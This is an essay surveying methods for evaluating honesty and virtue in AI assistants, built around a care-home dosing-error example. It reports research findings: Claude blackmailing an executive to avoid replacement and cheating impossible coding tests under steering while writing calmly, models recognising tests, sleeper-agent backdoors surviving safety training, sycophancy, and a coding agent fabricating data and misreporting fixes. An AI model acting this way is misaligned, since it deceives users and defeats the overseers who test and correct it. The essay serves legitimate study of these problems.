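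Someone has to decide which details are relevant, and people will disagree about some of them. The night staff thought it mattered that the assistant hadn't spoken to them before naming them, but the inspector didn't. Moral norms also vary between cultures. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve that problem, and they suggest that researchers may need to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. These disagreements limit what the method can establish about tact or loyalty more than about honesty, because hardly anyone thinks the day of the week affects whether a manager should hear about an overdose.

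### Noticing what matters

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* holds that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It recommends that readers check for themselves by giving one of the best models a moral problem. But a person who types in a moral problem has already noticed it, whereas nobody told the care-home assistant that its records contained one.

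Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that gave a model raw information and left it to find those features. In their view, the other evaluations do 99% of the work for the model and then test it on the remaining 1%.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways writers of test cases do this work. They cut background clutter, use words like "steal" and "lie", and end with a question that demands a choice. Written this way, the care-home case might read, "An assistant has recorded a dangerous overdose, and its manager wants it to cover up the mistake. Should it lie?" A more realistic version would be two pages of shift notes about a linen delivery, a birthday lunch and a broken kettle. The notes would also mention that one resident slept through breakfast and lunch,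 and that her sedative entry reads 10 milligrams. The pharmacy's list would be in a separate file, and no document would mention an error.

Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with members of the public on both kinds of case. Each model or person had to identify the relevant features, weight them, give reasons for their importance, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. For each case, the researchers chose the best of several human answers. Nearly 600 people then compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a model. The researchers first used 12 cases from earlier publications. They then removed morally loaded language from 12 unpublished cases, added irrelevant details, and repeated the experiment with these cases and new judges.

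On the published cases, four of the six models were better than the human answers at identifying relevant features, and none was worse. GPT-4o did best, and the estimates imply that a judge would prefer its list to the human one about 58% of the time. On the new cases, no model did better than the human answers at this, and three did worse. The estimated chance that a judge would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list fell from about 53% to 41%. The models still matched the human answers at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

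This is good evidence that the way a case is presented can make a model look better than it is, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The human answers and the judges changed along with the cases, so the models may have fallen behind partly because the people in the second experiment wrote better answers. The test still relies on acceptance, since ordinary readers decided which list was better. Kilov and colleagues had professional moral philosophers answer the new cases, and the judges didn't rate their answers above the public's on any of the five tasks. The philosophers may have been no better, or they may have noticed things whose importance the judges couldn't see. If so, the judges may have missed similar things in the models' answers.

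Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested models without judges. They generated 1,000 short cases and made noisy versions of each by adding irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an unrelated chat history. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of the clean and noisy versions, and a program measured how similar the lists were in meaning. The models' lists for clean and noisy versions of the same case had average similarities between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases, so the noise seems to have left most of the content intact. A much weaker model scored around 0.61 or lower in several conditions, which suggests that the measure can detect failures.

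A high average can still hide an important omission. The program matches each feature with the most similar one on the other list and averages the similarity scores. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the assistant lists ten features of the clean case, including the manager's false belief about the dose, and misses only that one in the noisy case. If the other nine match at 0.86 and the missing one's nearest match is 0.55, the average is 0.83. The assistant would get an excellent score despite missing the fact that gives it a reason to write to the manager. The researchers found that noise often changed the number of features a model listed, and they can't rule out that some of these changes were morally important. They also note that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same generic list every time.

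The two studies don't contradict each other. In 2025 the researchers compared older models with people, and in 2026 they compared newer models with themselves, so the more favourable 2026 result doesn't show whether the newer models notice as much as people do. In both studies, the researchers also asked for the morally relevant features. MINT Lab, the research group behind both studies, says in its *lab overview* that models still have to show they can notice such features unprompted in new areas. The buried-error test would come closer to testing this, because the evaluator asks only for a total.

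### Scoring the reasoning

If reasonable people can disagree about a verdict, an evaluator can score the reasoning behind it. *MoReBench* (2025) does this with 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria written by people. For the dosing error, an answer might gain points for noting that the manager doesn't know about the wrong dose, asking whether the resident has swallowed it, and considering the staff who opened the record. It might lose points for any suggestion of hiding the error. Two answers could then score equally well even if only one named the staff.

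MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of this research, reports that models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. We would expect this pattern from systems that had learned to be inoffensive. An answer that said only "report the error and seek advice" would suggest nothing harmful but would contain almost no reasoning.

However, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed the benchmark and found that the wording and coverage of its criteria partly explained the pessimistic result. For instance, a model could lose marks by making a good point that no criterion mentioned. The paper concludes that current models can identify and weigh moral considerations in structured dilemmas, but may still fail when they have to discover for themselves what matters. It recommends giving people the same tasks, which would make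 a figure like 41.5% much easier to interpret, since conscientious nurses might not score any higher.

Even perfect criteria would apply only to the reasoning a model writes down, which may not be what led to its verdict. The reasons a model gives can depend on when it gives them. The MINT Lab review describes a study by Samway and colleagues that put 640 versions of the trolley problem to more than 50 models. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards.

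An evaluator can check an assistant's stated reason by changing the case so that the reason no longer applies. If the assistant says it reported the wrong dose because the resident might be harmed, she can run the case again with an error that couldn't harm anyone, such as a misspelt brand name. If the assistant reports that error just as urgently, the danger to the resident was probably not its main reason. It may care about accurate records, or it may report every mismatch.

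### Whether the choices fit together

An assistant that judges some wrongs to be worse than others should make choices that are consistent with one another. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) imagine a system choosing between military targets. Striking target A would force civilians to watch soldiers die, striking B would destroy an ally's tank, and striking C would destroy a religious site. Suppose the system judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. It might defend each judgement eloquently, but no ranking of the three by wrongness fits all its choices. Choices that fit a ranking are called transitive.

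The researchers tested five models on seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. For each of the 21 possible pairs, they asked the model which wrong was worse. They did this with six sets of examples of different severity and with the options in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They could read the probability that each model assigned to either answer, so they didn't have to ask the same question many times.

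In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the model's choices if the model only had to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time in every pair. Only 8 sets fitted a ranking when the threshold was 90%. In 13 sets, the choices could have come from a mixture of several rankings. The models were far from choosing at random, since tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce choices that fit a ranking only about once in 400 attempts.

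The effect of the order of the options is more worrying. In 26 of 30 comparisons, listing the same options the other way round changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. In one set of examples, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and as the second least bad in the other. A model that always chose the first option could even produce a perfect ranking if the pairs happened to follow a consistent order, and reversing the pairs would then reverse the ranking.

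Many studies average a model's answers before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues did this, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for three of these models, the average ranking matched none of their 12 individual sets. The invented probabilities below show how averaging can produce a ranking that appears in none of the individual sets.

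| Probability of judging | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B worse than C | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| A worse than C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In the original order, this model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the reversed order, it judges B worse than A, C worse than B, and A worse than C. The averages suggest a sensible ranking of A, B and C, although the model follows no such ranking in either order.

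The models had to answer immediately, and they might have been more consistent if they could have reasoned first. GPT-5.2 did much better than the others. Its answers fitted a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and in 6 by the 90% standard. The order of options can affect people's moral judgements too, and a few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, deny that "worse than" has to be transitive. But it is hard to defend changing a moral judgement because someone listed the same two options in the opposite order.

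An intransitive ranking would make the care home's assistant hard for staff to predict. Suppose the assistant puts candour towards the manager above a resident's privacy, privacy above a colleague's confidence, and the colleague's confidence above candour. What it revealed would then depend on which two of these conflicted. A consistent ranking would make the assistant more predictable, but it wouldn't show that the assistant was honest, because a liar can rank wrongs consistently too.

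### Professed values and costly choices

If the shift manager asks the assistant whether reporting errors is important, it will almost certainly say yes. A 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, described in the MINT Lab review, tested whether such statements predict a model's judgements. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered a questionnaire about their general moral values and then judged particular wrongs. Each model was fairly consistent within each task, but their stated values explained only 1–10% of the variation in their judgements, against 17–38% for people. Both models are now old, and even people's stated values left most of the variation unexplained.

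Another study in the review bears more directly on honesty. Yuan and colleagues gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. When truth conflicted with loyalty, the models chose truth about 93% of the time. But the leading models gave consistent answers to reworded versions of the same dilemma only 60–80% of the time, so some of this apparent commitment to truth may have depended on the wording.

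These studies compare what models say in general with what they say about particular cases. To test what the assistant does, an evaluator has to make honesty conflict with something it is working towards, such as finishing a task or keeping a user happy. She could begin by asking it, in a neutral conversation, which dose it entered and which dose the pharmacy listed. If it answers accurately but later tells the manager that the entry was correct, she will know that it wasn't simply mistaken.

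She could then increase the downside of reporting an error in steps. At first, reporting might take the assistant a few extra minutes. Later it might make the assistant miss its target for the day, and finally also annoy the manager. Suppose two assistants each report 99 errors out of 100 when reporting has no downside, and 97 when it causes a short delay. At the final step, one still reports 95 and the other only 40. An evaluator who tested nothing harder than the short delay would have thought them equally honest.

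The evaluator also has to make sure she is testing honesty rather than obedience. An honest employee follows many instructions she dislikes, and an assistant might reasonably delay a report if the manager told it to deal with a fire alarm first. The test should therefore include legitimate requests as well as requests to mislead someone. An assistant shows honesty only if it follows the legitimate requests and refuses the misleading ones.

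A test reveals much less if the system can behave well without giving anything up. According to the MINT Lab review, Hendrycks and colleagues reduced software agents' immoral behaviour in simulated environments by 39% without making them worse at their tasks. This is encouraging for developers, but it doesn't show what the agents would have done if behaving well had meant failing.

Some reports also describe agents that seem to have misled users to please them. Common Dreams' *‘Caught Red-Handed’* (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, collected nearly 700 incidents of apparent deception that users posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault and invented data to support the claim. When the user confronted it, it said it had been rushing "so you'd stop being angry".

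The agent's own account of its motive is weak evidence. We also can't use the collection to estimate how common such conduct is, because it leaves out the conversations in which nothing went wrong, and few people post about an agent that admitted its mistake. But evaluators can use incidents like this as realistic situations to test.

### Training for the test

A developer can train a system on any published test. If mere performers learn to pass it as often as honest assistants do, a pass will no longer be evidence of honesty. This can happen without the developer intending it, because published tests and discussions of them can end up in the text that models learn from. The story of the sperm donor, for example, has now appeared in a scientific journal and the press.

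Evaluators can respond by writing new cases. Some of the researchers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey generate new dilemmas for each test run, and the 2026 study of moral sensitivity comes with software for generating more cases. New cases may still follow a familiar pattern, so an evaluator should also write new kinds of case. If the vendor has trained the assistant to report wrong doses, she can test it on a double-billed invoice or a missed physiotherapy appointment. A much higher score on published cases than on unpublished cases of similar difficulty would suggest that familiarity had inflated it.

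If evaluators keep a test secret, outsiders can't check it. Other researchers could challenge *MoReBench*'s conclusions only because they could examine its criteria. Evaluators could keep the next test secret and publish the previous one, as many examination boards do.

Unannounced observation makes it harder for a system to behave well only when it recognises a test. The care home could place an error in the assistant's ordinary work without warning it. But a planted overdose might reach a real resident, so the home would need a dummy record that nobody could use to dispense medicine. The assistant might notice that this record was unusual. A safer method is to wait until a pharmacist finds a real error, then check whether the assistant had come across it and what it did.

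Evaluators can also study long records of use. IBM's *The AI ethics illusion* describes Anthropic's analysis of more than 300,000 conversations with its model Claude. The researchers identified 3,307 different values in Claude's replies and found that it strongly resisted what a user wanted in about 3% of the conversations. Such a record is hard to game, because a developer can't train a model in advance on the exact conversations its users will start. But Claude often repeated values that users had just expressed, and a count of expressed values doesn't show whether its statements were true. The care home could learn more about honesty by comparing a year of the assistant's reports with the pharmacy's stock and the software's history of changes.

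Training for a test isn't always cheating. If the cases involved many kinds of error, user and incentive, and shared no superficial feature, a general tendency to tell the truth might be the easiest way to pass them all, and training on them might produce something close to honesty. To find out whether it had, evaluators would need cases unlike any in the training.

### What competence leaves out

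An accomplished swindler could pass most of these tests. She notices immediately what a frightened relative wants to believe, ignores details that don't matter, and can explain exactly why taking the relative's money would be wrong. She needs these abilities to swindle people well, and she will use them to give the right answer when a test doesn't require her to give anything up.

Most of the tests measure moral competence rather than virtue, and usually only in writing. The 2026 study of moral sensitivity calls this "analytical" competence and warns that it doesn't show how a model will act in practice. Snoswell and colleagues likewise say that models are currently much better at understanding moral reasons than at acting on them. The swindler is most likely to fail when honesty would require her to give up something she wants, so choices that involve such a sacrifice reveal more about virtue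 than written analysis does.

Honesty also has to last and extend beyond the test situations. An evaluator would want to repeat the tests in which honesty has a downside months later, after software updates, and in work that has nothing to do with medicine. She could also look for unprompted honesty. An honest person who finds she has been misreading a form will go back and check the forms she has already completed. If the assistant learned that it had misread a decimal point, the evaluator could see whether it checked its earlier entries without being told to.

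A follower of Driver would still want to know whether this conduct did residents any good, and an Aristotelian would want to know whether the assistant told the truth for its own sake. Behavioural tests can help the Aristotelian by removing other possible motives one at a time. The evaluator can arrange for a report to earn no praise, meet no target and protect nobody from an inspector. If the assistant still sends the report, those motives can't explain its behaviour, but there may be others that the evaluator hasn't thought of.

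## Evidence from inside the system and from its training

The vendor of the care-home assistant can rerun the afternoon with one detail of the case changed. It can also record the numbers the network computes while the assistant writes its report, change some of them, and see whether the report changes.

Suppressing individual representations in the network could separate explanations that fit the log equally well. Suppose the network represents that an inspection is due, and also that a resident may have swallowed ten times her dose. If the vendor suppresses the representation of the inspection and the assistant still writes the same report, it probably wasn't writing to satisfy inspectors. If suppressing the representation of danger stops the assistant from writing the report, concern for the resident explains the report better than a rule about mismatches does. The assistant reads the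 same words each time, so it has no altered case to recognise as a test.

All of this depends on finding the right representations.

### Finding, reading and altering a direction

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, partly by using information from earlier words. The list at a given layer is the model's activation there, and it defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space.

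An imaginary activation with only two numbers is enough to show the method. Suppose an evaluator wants a direction for honesty.

1. She runs the assistant on many honest reports and many evasive ones, and averages the activations for each kind. The honest average is (4, 3) and the evasive average is (1, −1).
2. She subtracts the second from the first, which gives (3, 4), and scales the result to a length of 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8). This is her candidate direction.
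3. To read a new activation, say (2, 1), she multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The honest average reads 4.8 and the evasive average −0.2, so the new report is slightly closer to the evasive ones.
4. To alter the activation, she adds a multiple of the direction while the model is writing. Adding it twice gives (3.2, 2.6), which reads 4.0. Subtracting it would push the reading down.

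Researchers call the last step steering. It tests whether the direction affects what the assistant writes, whereas a reading shows only that the direction is correlated with honest reports.

In a 2025 paper on "persona vectors", Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied this approach to character traits. Zare reports that they showed researchers can monitor and steer such traits through identifiable directions. She takes this as a sign that a model's persona is a setting someone can control rather than a commitment the model maintains. But alcohol makes some careful people careless, and we don't conclude that they were never careful. A trait that outsiders can change by intervening in the network might still be stable in ordinary use.

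### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most detailed study so far concerns emotions, which matter here because many accounts of virtue include feeling. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, looked for directions corresponding to emotions in the activations of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns also common in neutral text.

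The resulting directions responded to more than wording. The researchers raised the painkiller dose that a user mentioned taking from safe to dangerous and left the rest of the message unchanged. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell.

The researchers then steered the model in situations that tempted it to misbehave. In one, the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced, and it learned from emails that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write a program that added up a list of numbers impossibly fast, and it could cheat with a shortcut that worked only on lists like those in the tests. The table shows how often it misbehaved when the researchers added or subtracted a vector 5% as long as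 a typical activation.

| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Cheating on seven impossible programming tasks rose from about 5% when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" to about 70% when they strongly added it.

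Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more sycophantic, so a calmer model is not necessarily a better one. Steering away from them reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. For example, when a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the belief. When steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift. This fits Aristotle's account of the friendly person as someone between the flatterer and the quarrelsome person.

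The study also gives further reason to doubt how much evaluators can see. In the programming task, the model steered towards desperation sometimes cheated while writing calm, methodical prose, so a reader of the transcript would have seen no sign of desperation. For the blackmail experiment, the researchers had to use an earlier version of the model, because the final one so often recognised the scenario as a test that it did not blackmail anyone.

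These directions are not dispositions, though. They track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, including a user's or a fictional character's, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant. A disposition would be something like a tendency to become desperate after failing and to cheat when desperate. The study traced part of that sequence. The reading for "desperate" rose as the model kept failing the tests and fell once its shortcut passed.

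What the directions represent is also disputed. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduced much of the evidence from reading the directions by using static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest can contain many of the words usually found near "desperate" without using that word. This weakens the claim that readings alone reveal a concept of desperation. It doesn't explain the steering results, because adding the direction changed how often the model cheated, whatever the direction represents.

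*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with emotion in animals and people, where emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. Claude's representations changed its output without any such reorganisation. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything. An Aristotelian who thinks virtue requires fitting feelings would therefore find little support here for calling Claude virtuous, while a functionalist might find some, depending on which of emotion's functions a virtue needs.

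### What an honesty feature would have to do

Suppose the vendor says it has found an "honesty" feature, a direction that was strongly active while the assistant wrote its report. Someone chose that name, so the care home needs a way to check whether it is accurate.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for calling an internal state a representation of what a model believes. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The table adapts the four conditions to honesty.

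| Condition | What it requires of a belief | What would count against an honesty feature |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | It is just as active when the assistant apologises for an error that never happened |
| Coherence | Readings agree across rewordings and fit together logically | Its reading changes when the same facts appear in blunter language |
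| Uniformity | One method of reading works across subjects | It works for doses but not for invoices |
| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write | Suppressing it leaves the assistant's reports as truthful as before |

Meeting one condition is not enough without the others. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined another team's probes, small programs that use a model's activations to predict which sentences it represents as true. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but none of those sentences contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned to detect something that happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences. A feature found by comparing frank confessions with evasions might likewise detect an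 apologetic tone rather than frankness.

Coherence has a similar weakness. A probe trained only for coherence could pick up whether a sentence is true or whether most Westerners believe it, because both are coherent properties of sentences.

Models may not meet the uniformity requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They describe uniformity as a practical requirement, since a model could track the truth piecemeal, which researchers would struggle to measure. The assistant might be honest about both doses and invoices even if the two kinds of honesty had nothing in common internally. But then internal measurements that indicated honesty about doses would be no reason to trust it with invoices.

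To test whether a model uses an internal state, a researcher alters the state and sees whether the relevant behaviour changes. If she makes a model treat "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, it should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain. To test honesty, she would suppress the feature associated with it and see whether the assistant began to leave people with false beliefs. She should also try an equally large change in a random direction, because any large enough change can make a model's reports less accurate.

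A model could represent truth perfectly without being honest. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a deceptive model would also do better with more true beliefs. An honesty feature would have to connect what the assistant takes to be true with what it lets other people believe. For example, it might activate when a correct but incomplete sentence is about to mislead the manager, and cause the assistant to add the missing fact.

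Zare applies the same conditions to the emotion directions. She finds strong evidence that they influence output and partial evidence of coherence, but uniformity has not been established. She also argues that accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions, which can be fitting or unfitting but not true or false. Honesty is a mixed case because it involves both a factual question, whether the report matches what the assistant represents about the dose, and a non-factual one, whether the report may leave out a colleague's name.

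### Push, hold and release

A feature could meet all four conditions now and then disappear after the next update or give way under modest pressure. Zare proposes a test for something more lasting.

1. Take two systems that behave equally well when evaluated but came to do so by different routes. For example, one might have learned in training to respond to the reasons for reporting errors, while the other only has an instruction to report them or learned to respond to signs of being evaluated.
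2. Push the relevant activations in both systems away from their usual values, and keep pushing for some time.
3. Stop, and give both systems new situations that don't repeat the original instruction or any cue associated with reward.
4. Compare how far, and how reliably, each returns to good conduct.

This is a proposal. Zare reports no trial of it, and nobody appears to have published one since.

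The comparison is necessary because a return to normal proves nothing by itself. Steering leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so the network computes as it did before once the researcher stops adding the vector. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found something similar within a single pass through a network. Its experiments added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all fourteen cases, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. It disappeared because the network had not yet turned the vector into changes that would remain after the subtraction, not because the model had resisted the steering.

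When the steering stops, an assistant without long-term memory keeps only the text it has already written. Zare therefore measures recovery over successive exchanges, in which the assistant reads its own earlier output. In the care home, the vendor could steer the assistant into writing two evasive reports, stop steering it, and ask for the week's summary. The assistant might correct the two reports or continue in the same style. If an assistant that had only been instructed to be honest corrected them just as often after the instruction was removed, the test would not have distinguished between the two assistants.

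Some models do recover while they are still being steered. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered five models towards irrelevant topics while they answered questions. By its main measure, only the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, often stopped partway through, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the question. The model's own corrections improved its answers 2.1 times as much as relevant text of the same length did, so having relevant text to continue from didn't fully explain the recovery. But the study tested recovery from distraction, not from a temptation to mislead anyone, and it didn't include a second system with the same conduct and a different history.

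Conduct can also recover while the underlying change remains. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose parameters researchers had edited to make the effect of steering permanent. After further training on ordinary tasks, some models went back to their old behaviour even though the edits were still there. An evaluator who saw only the behaviour might think the old disposition had been restored, when the training might instead have masked the edit's effect.

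A system that passes Zare's test may still be vicious, as she acknowledges. She cites a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which models had learned to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. The misbehaviour survived several kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on examples meant to provoke the misbehaviour could teach them to hide it rather than stop. If the assistant had a settled habit of protecting the home's reputation, it might return to that habit after every push, and its recovery would look as strong on a graph as a virtuous system's.

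### What developers aim at and what they measure

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution of about 22,000 words describing the character it wants its model Claude to have. According to *Does Anthropic's Constitution Really Capture Virtue Ethics?*, the company describes its goal in terms that resemble virtue ethics, as a good and wise agent that can use judgement in many kinds of situations. The essay casts doubt on whether the method fits this goal, because the constitution still contains many separate rules and principles for the model to weigh.

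That isn't a strong reason for doubt, since parents also start with rules, and some of their children go on to develop judgement. A better reason is that, although the constitution shapes the training, a reader can't tell from it which sentences changed the model's conduct, or by how much. *Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes Anthropic as saying only that it uses the constitution "at various stages of the training process".

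In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published their whole method for training a model to fit a written description of a character. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, such as "humorous" and "loving". A larger model answered questions while playing each persona, and the researchers trained three small models to favor those answers over their own. Each small model then generated 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

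To measure the result, the researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. Another model read the reply and judged which trait it showed. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rate about 150 traits the way chess federations rate players. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after. The trained personas were also harder for users to break than prompted or steered ones. This resembles the comparison Zare wants, except that the pressure came from messages rather than from changes to the activations.

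These results show that training on a description can give a model a recognisable and fairly robust manner. The researchers say that their method changes manner more than content, and they designed their measurements accordingly. An assistant could score very high on "candid" without anyone checking whether what it said was true. The judge was also the model that had written the original examples, so it may have been especially good at recognising its own idea of each trait.

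One of the 11 personas was a saboteur that hides malice in seemingly helpful advice. The researchers produced it by the same steps as the persona devoted to human flourishing, which tells people hard truths. We therefore learn little about an AI's character from knowing that its vendor used character training, even if we also know what character the vendor wanted.

The details of training are more informative than its aim. If the vendor's records show that raters never saw the pharmacy's list, a habit of sounding candid becomes a more likely explanation of the assistant's report. If the training contained no dosing errors, a learned rule about them becomes less likely. Sofroniew and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the later stages of training raised Claude's readings for "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered those for "playful" and "exuberant". The shift was about the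 same for neutral and emotionally difficult questions, so it looks more like a general change of mood than a lesson about particular situations.

Noller (2026) accepts that models trained on a constitution show stable patterns guided by norms, but denies that these patterns amount to virtue or moral character. He holds that virtue requires a body, feeling and practical judgement. He instead uses "artificial moral character" to mean the way people make their own moral commitments last by building them into technical systems. On this view, the candour in the care home's log belongs to a wider arrangement that includes the people who wrote the constitution, the raters, the vendor and the manager who acts on the report.

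This has the practical advantage of keeping those people responsible. When the assistant misleads someone, the home will ask who designed it and who was supposed to check its work, instead of blaming a flaw in its character. But the home also needs to know what the assistant will do when nobody checks, so it has to study the stable patterns that Noller concedes exist, whatever it calls them.

### Asking the assistant

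It would be much easier to ask the assistant why it reported the error. It may be right if it answers that the resident might have been harmed, but its explanation could also leave out something that influenced its conduct. Claude wrote calmly while it cheated, which shows that what a model writes while working can leave out such an influence.

Training can also produce self-descriptions directly. The reflections in the character-training study included the models' biographies of themselves. A Llama model with a nonchalant persona made up the claim that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and such passages then became part of its training. If a vendor trains an assistant on thousands of statements that it values honesty, another such statement is only evidence that the training affected what it says. Maiya and colleagues avoided relying on self-reports partly because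 earlier studies had found only a weak correlation between what models say about their personalities and how people perceive them.

A model's self-reports can be accurate. Zare describes a 2025 study by Lindsey in which researchers added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model what it detected. They could check the answer because they knew what they had added. Some models sometimes identified the concept correctly, but the ability was unreliable and depended on how the researchers asked. This is a reason to test an assistant's self-knowledge before relying on it.

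The home can also treat the assistant's explanation as a lead. If the assistant says it was thinking of the resident, the vendor knows which representation to look for and suppress. If suppressing it leaves the report unchanged, the explanation was probably wrong, though not necessarily a lie. Zare holds that reliable self-report is neither necessary nor sufficient for having stable values, and an honest nurse who can't explain her honesty would support that view.

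### Which dispositions are good

With better instruments, the vendor might one day show exactly which considerations led to the report, how strongly each one counted, and how much pressure it would take to change them. That would answer many of the questions the log can't, but evaluators would still have to judge whether those are the considerations an honest assistant ought to respond to.

Zare's account includes this limit. She describes virtue as a tendency to return to a region of internal states that suit the situation. Researchers can measure how far a state lies from that region only after someone has specified what responding well would be, because the activations don't mark the region's boundary.

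Suppose the vendor finds the feature that led the assistant to name the two staff members who had opened the record, and it meets every condition and recovers whenever it is disturbed. The inspector might ask the vendor to strengthen the feature, and the night staff might ask the vendor to remove it. They could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the request, because their dispute is about what colleagues owe one another.

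## When apparent virtue is enough for the purpose

The care home has to decide what the assistant may do while the inspector and the night staff still disagree about what colleagues owe one another. It makes similar decisions about people all the time. An agency nurse gets the keys to the medicine cupboard on her first night, although nobody there knows whether she is honest. The home knows roughly what it is counting on her to do and what could happen if she doesn't.

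### Relying on something and trusting it

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people, which means depending on their good will, from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the local shop's shelves may still rely on the owner to protect his profits, even if they no longer trust him.

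The home relies on the assistant if it expects correct records and prompt reports, whatever the reason. It trusts the assistant if it expects reports because the assistant has some regard for the residents or the truth.

Baier adds that trust usually gives the trusted person some discretion. A parent who sends a child to post an important letter trusts him to bring it home if the mailboxes turn out to be sealed, instead of leaving it on the ledge. The same discretion lets a dishonest person do harm and pass it off as an honest mistake. A babysitter who decided to paint the nursery purple would exceed the limits of her discretion, however good her intentions, and so would an assistant that adjusted a resident's prescription out of kindness.

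### The case for safe machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that we should ask for safe, reliable machines and stop trying to build moral ones. A machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, leaves the decision to the human operator. People have long made dangerous machines safer by adding guards, and they restrict where such machines are used, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe it cares about them.

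For many jobs this is good advice. If the assistant only has to compare entries with the pharmacy's list and alert a pharmacist to any difference, the home can test how often it alerts the pharmacist when it should, without assessing its honesty. *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) makes a similar point about cash machines. A machine that pays out the right amount is reliable, but calling it honest is like a child calling a cuddly toy good.

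Formosa and Ryan reply in *Making Moral Machines* that safety isn't always enough. A safe robot won't push you into a river, but it may not pull you out. A robot that aims only at safety might press a patient to take medicine he has a right to refuse. A robot triage nurse would have to decide whose safety came first. Designers also can't always restrict a machine to situations they have planned for. A dishwasher is safe partly because it keeps the washing inside a box. The equivalent for driverless cars would be zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Everyone outside those zones would still be exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous than driverless cars.

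The assistant's comparison of two lists would fit in such a box, but its conversations with frightened relatives wouldn't, because nobody can write down in advance everything a relative might ask.

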